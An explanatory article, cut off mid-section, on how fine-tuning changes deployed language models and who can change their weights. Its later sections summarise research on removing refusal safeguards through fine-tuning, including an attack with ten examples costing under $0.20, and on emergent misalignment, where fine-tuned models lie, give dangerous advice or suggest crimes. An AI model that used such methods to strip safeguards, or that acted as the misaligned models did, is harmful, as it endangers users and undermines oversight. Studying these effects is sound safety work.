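# Fine-tuning deployed AI models: who can change the weights and what safeguards apply

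## What a deployed model consists of and who can change it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and it changes the weights or adds new ones. A deployed model may use the same weights to answer millions of people, and the company that deployed it is not always the only party able to change them. Some companies let customers train a customised version. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can alter a copy. An employee or an intruder might also change the weights without permission. How much a change affects other people depends on which copy of the weights it alters and how that copy is protected.

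### Weights, training and snapshots

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a matching definition for AI. It divides a model into its architecture, its parameters (which include the weights) and the code that runs it. The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many layers of simple units there are and how they connect. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a weight. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The layers combine these numbers using the weights, and out comes a probability for every token the model could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In symbols, the model computes

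p(next token | context; W)

where W stands for the weights and the context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, conversation, documents, stored memories. With the architecture fixed, a person can change the probabilities only by changing the context or changing W. Someone who writes "answer in French" changes the context. Fine-tuning changes W.

A model's weights cost a great deal to produce but very little to copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, which would fit on a 128 GB memory stick. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip.

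The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages in which developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. For leading models, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for use, through methods that include supervised fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models to reason step by step, use tools such as web search, and refuse requests for things like illicit advice.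 A model that reaches the public has therefore usually been fine-tuned already, and a customer or downloader who fine-tunes it again is using the same kind of operation that trained it to refuse.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ties each snapshot to a model ID, the name a customer's software uses to request it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights behind an existing ID and releases each new version under a new one. By contrast, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated `chat-latest`, a name that points to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. Software that requests `chat-latest` can start getting answers from different weights even if the customer changes nothing.

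### One snapshot, many users

A busy service runs many identical copies of a snapshot. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a scheduler sends each request to one of a group of machines that each host a replica of the model. *LLM-Pilot* (2024) explains that each machine processes requests from different people in a single batch, which new requests can join while it is in progress.

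Companies batch requests to reduce costs. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) explains that requests in a batch can share the overhead of moving weights within the hardware because they all use the same weights. A company that kept a complete separate set of weights for each customer would lose much of that saving. This is one reason to use an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original weights unchanged.

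Answering people does not change the model's weights. Training runs a forward calculation, which produces a prediction, and then a backward one, which determines how to adjust each weight. Serving runs only the forward calculation. The model also carries nothing over between requests (Zou and colleagues call it "stateless"), so the application has to resend the whole conversation at every turn. Servers cache intermediate results for text they have already processed, and in the production traffic that Zou and colleagues examined, 80.6% of requests could reuse cached results for at least 90% of their text. The cache only saves time, because the server could recompute those results from the same text and weights.

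Users can still influence the weights, though more slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often gather feedback from deployment and use it for further fine-tuning. This produces a new snapshot and leaves the old one unchanged.

### The path of a request

Suppose that a railway company runs a help assistant on a model hosted by the model's developer, and a passenger asks for a refund. The railway's software first assembles the context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the railway's instructions to discuss only travel and follow its refund policy. It then adds any notes that a memory feature has kept from the passenger's earlier visits, followed by the conversation so far and the new message.

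All of this goes to the developer's service, where an input filter checks it for harmful content and can block it, log it or let it through. The scheduler picks a machine, which uses the weights to generate a reply from the context, one token at a time. An output filter then checks the reply, though services differ in which checks they run and in what order. The railway's software adds the reply to the conversation, and the process repeats when the passenger asks another question.

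The passenger might tell the assistant to ignore the refund policy. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve such conflicts by putting system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally the model's own earlier output and tool results. The railway's policy would normally be in a developer message, so it would outrank the passenger's request. Following this order is a tendency that the models learned in training and that is stored in their weights. No separate program enforces it, and it can fail.

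Behaviour can change at any point along this path, but some changes reach much further than others. The passenger's message affects one conversation, while a stored memory also affects that passenger's later ones. When the railway edits its system prompt, behaviour changes for every passenger who uses the assistant but not for the developer's other customers. A developer who adjusts a filter, the router that directs requests, or the rule that picks each token from the probabilities can affect every customer whose traffic passes through it. Anthropic warns that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences even when the model ID and weights stay the same. A change to a copy of the weights affects everyone whose requests go to that copy.

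Users can't easily tell these changes apart. If a railway's assistant has become stricter since last week, a passenger cannot know from its answers whether the railway rewrote its instructions, the developer tightened a filter, or the model name in the railway's software now points to a different snapshot.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Model-level safeguards are protections built into the weights. The most familiar is refusal training. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with hazardous biosecurity knowledge, so that the weights hold less of it. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, usage monitoring and account bans. A filter may be a neural network with its own weights, but it counts as system-level because it is separate from the model it protects.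 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

The distinction matters most when weights move to someone else's machine, because the copy includes the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones. OpenAI told businesses adopting gpt-oss that in some settings they would have to add safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. It titled the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would be building the systems. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia warn in joint guidance for companies that once an organisation holds the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally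 enforceable". For example, a hosted service can label AI-made content by adding a watermark to each output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a person who runs the weights at home can skip that step. They can also use fine-tuning to remove labelling that the developer built into the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model-level safeguard, even unintentionally, but it doesn't directly affect a filter that runs on a server someone else controls, so it matters a great deal who hosts the model after fine-tuning. A host can inspect requests, replies, and the model's written reasoning steps and internal calculations, all of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as places to monitor and intervene.

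### Closed, open-weight and open source

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and its hosting partners. Everyone else uses it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Claude is closed, although customers can reach it through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. The developer of a closed model may still offer a fine-tuning service, which trains a customised model on a customer's data while the weights usually stay on the provider's machines.

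An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 or the gpt-oss models, is one whose weights the developer has published for download. People often call such models open source, but the Open Source Initiative's definition requires much more. The developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It need only describe data that it cannot share. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Llama does not meet this definition because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, its licence is restrictive and Meta supplies the code for running the model but not for training it. The gpt-oss models have a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but the model card gives only a general description of the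 training data.

This difference matters less for fine-tuning than one might expect, because changing a model's behaviour requires the weights, some new examples and enough computing power, but not the original data. Publishing the weights is what gives others this ability. As Tse and colleagues note, a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again.

### Four positions from which weights can be changed

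An ordinary user of a chat app cannot change the weights. The people who can fall into four groups, and the table gives the typical case for each.

| Position | What the person holds | Whom a change affects | Who could detect it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's authorised staff | The original weights, the training code and data, and control over which snapshot the service runs | Everyone whose requests go to the new snapshot | Colleagues who review and test it; outsiders see only changed behaviour | The developer, by returning to an earlier snapshot |
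| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Their own training data and the right to use the customised model, usually without the weights themselves | Users of the customised model only | The provider, which can check the training data, the finished model and its traffic | The customer, by going back to the standard model; the provider, by withdrawing the customised one |
| Anyone holding published weights | A complete copy, under their own control | Users of that copy, and anyone who downloads it if the holder republishes it | People who examine a republished copy; possibly nobody if it stays private | The holder, for that copy; a hosting site can remove an upload but cannot recall downloads |
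| Insider or thief acting without authority | Access to the developer's weights, or a stolen copy | Everyone on the service if the person alters the live weights; users of the stolen copy if the person takes one | The developer's security staff, if they notice the tampering or the theft | The developer, for tampering with its own service; nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy |

The last row covers both tampering with the live weights and stealing them. Tampering could reach every user at once, but the developer still controls the service and can restore a clean snapshot. Theft leaves the service untouched and creates a copy outside it. A thief would be in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, except that closed models are on average more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights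 was known as of December 2025, though it does report other security breaches at leading AI companies.

One organisation can also occupy two positions. A firm that downloads open weights, fine-tunes them and sells an assistant built on the result is a holder of published weights in relation to the original developer. It fills the developer's role for its own customers, because it chooses the snapshot, runs the filters and can roll back a bad update. If the original developer later finds a flaw and publishes corrected weights, those customers benefit only if the firm adopts them.

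The file the firm downloaded may also not be the original, since someone else could have altered the model and re-uploaded it. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published. The firm cannot confirm this by testing how the model behaves, however many tests it runs.

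## How fine-tuning changes the weights

Each step of fine-tuning, as in other training, runs the model forwards to get a prediction and then backwards to adjust the weights. To judge the prediction, the training software needs either a reply that the trainer wants or a way to score replies. A run usually repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a target reply y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position, the software gives the model the prompt plus the correct tokens so far and looks up the probability of the correct next token. It combines these probabilities into a single number, the loss:

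L(W) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; W)

A target token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigns it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so the largest contributions come from tokens to which the model assigned very low probability.

The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving each weight a little in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

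W_new = W − η ∇L(W)

Here ∇L(W) is the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples. An optimiser such as Adam also adjusts the step for each weight, using a running record of that weight's earlier gradients.

Suppose a law firm wants its assistant to open letters with "Dear", and the model currently gives "Dear" a probability of 0.10 and "Hi" a probability of 0.90. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) The model computes these probabilities from two scores by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that they add up to 1. For this kind of loss, the gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the target, which is 1 for "Dear" and 0 for "Hi". The table shows one step of size 1 on the scores.

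| | "Dear" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Probability before | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Score after | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Probability after | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.91. A second step on the same example would raise the probability of "Dear" to 0.69, and a third would raise it to 0.81. The steps have less effect over time because the gradient shrinks as the model gets closer to the target.

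The example simplifies one thing. A real model doesn't store a score for "Dear" that the software can adjust. It calculates the score from weights that it also uses for every other prompt, so changing them moves other answers too. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analysed how training on one example affects the model's prediction on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the result for a prompt x′ that was not in the training step:

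change in log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gap between prediction and target on the training example. K measures how similar the two prompts are by how far their scores depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If the firm's assistant also writes short emails, and K between the email and letter prompts is half of K between the letter prompt and itself, the step above would raise the probability of "Dear" in emails from 0.10 to about 0.21, though nobody trained the assistant on emails. For an unrelated prompt, K may be close to zero. This spillover between prompts lets a model apply its training to new questions, but it also causes unintended effects. The formula is accurate only for a small step, and a long training run can also change K.

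### Training on preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply a good reply, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects these choices and trains a separate reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score well.

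A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained only to raise its score may learn to exploit them. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the language model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p_W ‖ p_ref)

where r is the reward, p_W is the model in training and p_ref is the reference. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. To calculate it, the software takes the log of the new probability divided by the old one and averages over the new model's own outputs. In the letter example, that log is 1.39 for "Dear" and −0.41 for "Hi". Weighted by the new probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, they average about 0.31. The developer chooses β, which sets the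 price of moving.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty also keeps the model near text like the reward model's training data, where its scores are more trustworthy. In theory, the best model under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "Dear" earns a reward of 1 and "Hi" earns 0, then β = 1 raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.10 to 0.23, β = 0.5 raises it to 0.45, and β = 0.1 raises it above 0.99. The choice of β can therefore matter as much as the reward. Real training only approximates this ideal, because nobody can list every possible reply.

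*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the same formula in reverse. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the model, so a developer can train on the pairs directly without building a reward model. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [p_W(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [p_W(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)] )

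where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model is how the KL penalty enters, although the formula has no separate penalty term.

Training a model to make a rejected reply less likely can have an odd side effect, which Ren calls the squeezing effect. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "Hi", 0.08 for "Hello" and 0.02 for "Dear", and the software takes one step of size 1 on the scores to make "Dear" less likely. "Dear" drops to 0.003, but "Hello" also halves to 0.04, though no example mentioned it. "Hi" rises to 0.96, because most of the freed probability goes to whichever option was already most likely.

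A developer can also replace the reward model with an automatic grader, such as a program that marks a maths answer right or wrong. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two kinds of loss. Supervised fine-tuning averages −log p(y|x) over replies from an outside source. Reinforcement learning averages −A(x, y) log p(y|x) over replies the model has just produced. Here A is the advantage, which is a reply's score minus the average score of the model's replies to the same prompt. If the model writes ten openings and a grader gives 1 point for the single "Dear" and 0 for each "Hi", the average is 0.1, so "Dear" has an advantage of 0.9 and each "Hi" has −0.1. At the starting probabilities, all ten would be "Hi" about 35% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from that group. DAPO, a widely used algorithm, avoids this by choosing groups that contain both right and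 wrong answers.

DAPO also drops the KL penalty, as *ARMOR* (2026) describes. Too strong a penalty can stop a model from exploring new replies, but in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a similar algorithm collapse, with errors rising during training. The models in that experiment were trained from scratch, and the penalty tied them to their own recent outputs instead of a fixed reference, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

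Reinforcement learning also seems to stay fairly close to the original model without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, on maths, science questions and tool use. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task while moving less far from the original model in KL and losing less of its earlier ability. They attribute this to the model training only on replies it already tends to give. If several openings would earn the reward, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the likeliest one, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever opening the annotator happened to write. To check this, they tried a version that learned only from the model's correct answers. It behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that where the replies come from matters more than whether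 the model also learns from wrong ones. They did not test the largest models.

### How far the weights move

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a small change to the weights does not always mean a small change in behaviour. In a toy image-recognition task, the KL distance between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs accounted for 96% of the variation in how much earlier skill a model lost, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. A KL distance measured on the new task can still miss changes in behaviour on other tasks.

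Researchers have also disagreed about whether reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model. Earlier work reported that many weights did not change at all, and Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. Developers often store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise format, performance was the same but no weights stayed unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found a range of tiny shifts in its reinforcement learning runs, all smaller than 1% of the typical spread of the original weights.

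### Training an adapter with LoRA

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, requires a lot of memory because the software stores gradients and the optimiser's records alongside the weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion parameters. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 128 GB, and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights fit on a memory stick, would need almost 1.9 TB.

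Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the narrow dimension of the two thin matrices, and α is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 8. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original matrix. A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering the layer into 8, and B expands those 8 into 4,096 corrections to the layer's output. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapted model gives exactly the same probabilities as the original model.

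But the correction can draw on only eight independent patterns, no matter how many examples the trainer supplies. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs only a few such patterns, and their early results supported this. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. More recent methods need even less memory. Li and colleagues report that an individual can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and that researchers have fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB chip.

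LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the multiplications for a matrix with N rows and columns. Full fine-tuning needs 3N² per token: N² for the forward calculation, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to find the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA avoids the last N² but adds about 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 0.39% as many numbers as full fine-tuning but needs 67% of the computation. This matters where a law measures a modification by the computing power it used.

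Even that saving can disappear if LoRA needs more steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on a reasoning task with both methods. At rank 8, LoRA took 1.56 times as many steps and used 0.95 times the total computation. At rank 64, the figures were 1.13 and 0.85. The paper ran each setting only once, so the ratios are rough.

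### Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, but *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises later work that found gaps between the two methods, especially for code and mathematics. In a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Adapters of rank 256 closed the gap for training on instructions but not for continued pre-training on large amounts of text.

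Thinking Machines Lab offered an explanation for much of the conflict. Its researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when they applied it to all layers. It did worse when they applied it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, even with a similar number of trained parameters. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to those layers. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so comparing the methods at the same rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some settings when the batches were large.

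For reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. According to the study, this is because a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information. Its maths training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the grades carried at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. This reasoning applies to the common algorithms that learn from a single score per attempt, and richer feedback might need a larger adapter.

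These results are good evidence that LoRA can learn the training task as well as full fine-tuning, but they don't establish that the two methods produce the same model. For supervised training, Thinking Machines Lab compared the loss and did not test what else had changed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices themselves, breaking each one down into a set of directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA at low ranks added strong new ones, which the researchers named "intruder dimensions", that bore little resemblance to any of the old ones. When the researchers weakened these new directions after training, the model recovered some of its earlier ability and lost very little on the new task.

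LoRA still usually preserved more of the original model than full fine-tuning did. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports the same tendency for instruction training. In *What Broke & Why*, LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the input and output layers unchanged. But this depends on the settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that some choices of α and learning rate made LoRA lose more than full fine-tuning, even though accuracy on the new task was nearly identical. They also found that the new directions built up when they trained a model on several tasks in a row. An adapter's small file size therefore doesn't show how much the model has changed, and finding that out still requires testing the model.

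### Many customers on one base

Because LoRA doesn't change the original weights, a provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and give each customer a separate adapter. For example, if a law firm and a railway company have adapters on the same machine, it can process their requests in the same batch. At each adapted layer, the machine multiplies both requests by the shared matrix W, then adds the correction from each customer's adapter to that customer's result only, so neither adapter affects the other customer's replies. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, each correction adds about 0.39% to the number of multiplications.

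Adapters take up far less storage than full copies of a model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB, compared with 354 GB for one base model and 100 adapters of 35 MB each. *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 customised versions of the Mistral-7B model to thousands of users from a single chip, loading each adapter from storage when a request needed it. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that can serve thousands of adapters from one machine. Serving many adapters with one base model is now a standard feature of software for running models, which makes it practical for a company to sell fine-tuning as a service.

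Replacing the shared snapshot, by contrast, can change the answers for every customer at once. It also creates a problem for existing adapters. The law firm's B and A are a correction to the old W, so adding them to different weights produces a combination nobody has trained or tested. The provider must either keep the old base running for the law firm or train a new adapter. Keeping several old bases running uses some of the memory that sharing was meant to save.

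### Merging and undoing

A provider can also merge an adapter into the base model by calculating W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as an ordinary set of weights. Li and colleagues note that a merged model answers one customer's requests without extra computation. But it takes up as much space as the base model, and other customers can't share it. Someone who receives only the merged file gets a single set of weights, with nothing marking which part came from the adapter.

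How easily a change can be undone depends on what people have kept:

- If the adapter is still separate, the provider can stop applying it. The base weights never changed, so the original model returns exactly.
- If someone has merged the adapter, Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting it recovers the original. With a low-precision format such as bfloat16, rounding can leave small differences, so it is safer to reload a saved copy of the base.
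- After full fine-tuning, the reliable way back is a saved copy of the earlier snapshot. Some services also save intermediate versions during training, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists these as checkpoints that customers can use.

Without a saved copy or the adapter, a person might try to reverse the change with more training, but this doesn't exactly undo the earlier steps. In the letter example, one step raised the probability of "Dear" from 0.10 to 0.40. An equal step with "Hi" as the target lowers it only to 0.23, because the gradient depends on the model's current weights. More steps could bring "Dear" back to 0.10 on that prompt, but many sets of weights give that same probability, and they can give different results on other prompts. A model that passes a test after retraining may therefore still differ from the original on prompts the test did not cover.

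## Effects beyond the training examples

Training on one kind of prompt can have mild effects on responses to other kinds, as when training on letters made the law firm's emails more likely to open with "Dear". Since 2023, researchers have found side effects that are much harder to predict from the training data. For instance, a model trained on harmless examples may start answering requests it used to refuse.

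### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of replies with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2.

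Those runs imitated an attacker, but others used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after each run, so a change of instructions can't explain the difference. With Llama-2, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

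Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their refusal training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. The spillover formula shows how such a conflict could arise. Every example in a dataset like Alpaca raises the probability that the model starts to answer, and none raises the probability that it declines. If the model's response to a harmful request depends on some of the same weights as its response to an ordinary one, this training also raises the probability that it starts to answer the harmful request, though by a smaller amount.

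Both models are now several generations old, but *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer ones. The researchers trained models to write database queries in SQL, solve school maths problems or summarise conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Before | After SQL | After maths | After summarising |
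|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 12.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

A different program judged these replies, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. The rate rose in every case in the table, and how much it rose depended heavily on the harmless task. In their own tests for *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that purely harmless samples can weaken safety training.

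The damage was surprisingly easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained each open-weight model further on a single example, a refusal selected from 256 candidates. The share of harmful requests answered fell below its starting level in all three models, with almost no loss on the new task. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, and the share returned to 0.0%. By contrast, when Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 22.1% of the requests. One likely reason is that the single refusal came last, so no further helpful examples counteracted it.

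If one example can repair a model, the model has probably kept its information about what is harmful. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* by training three models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests about cybersecurity, but a simple classifier that read their internal activity could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. This shows that the information was still there but no longer reliably led to a refusal. It doesn't prove that the original refusal mechanism was intact, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each model.

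### Loss of earlier skills

When a customer fine-tunes a model, the training can weaken its refusals and other things it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures only how well the model fits the new examples, so it does not directly protect what the model could do before.

After fine-tuning on SQL, Llama-2 answered 15.4% of the harmful requests it was tested on, up from none. Its score on the SQL task rose from 14.9 to 99.4, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 45.81 to 45.78. GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell by 0.05 points after SQL fine-tuning. A customer who checked only the new task and general knowledge would have missed the change in how Llama-2 handled harmful requests.

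Other training does more damage to a model's general abilities. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on lists of numbers and found that its general ability to predict text got worse as training went on. Tian and colleagues tested a defence that added refusals during training on harmful data, and the defended models solved about ten percentage points more programming problems than the undefended ones. This suggests that the harmful data had reduced the undefended models' skill. Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much a model forgets tracks how far its outputs move, which also suggests that long or aggressive training would do more damage than a short run on SQL.

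### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a side effect of fine-tuning much broader than weaker refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that on questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

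The researchers ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The insecure code alone therefore couldn't explain the effect, and the researchers hypothesized that it depended on whether the replies implied bad intentions.

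Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same wording, the rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o and near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code. A legitimate reason in the training data seems to have limited GPT-4.1's misalignment to similar prompts without removing it.

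Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. All the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

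Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse a direct request for harm while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues also saw the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning removes refusals.

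The effect appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models as well as OpenAI's, and even a rank-1 LoRA adapter can produce it. Turner and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. But the rates are low in many other conditions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned in a standard test. Rates also vary widely between test questions.

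### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features (2.1 million in this case), each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They asked the model the same 44 questions before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. Then they strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model gave misaligned answers.

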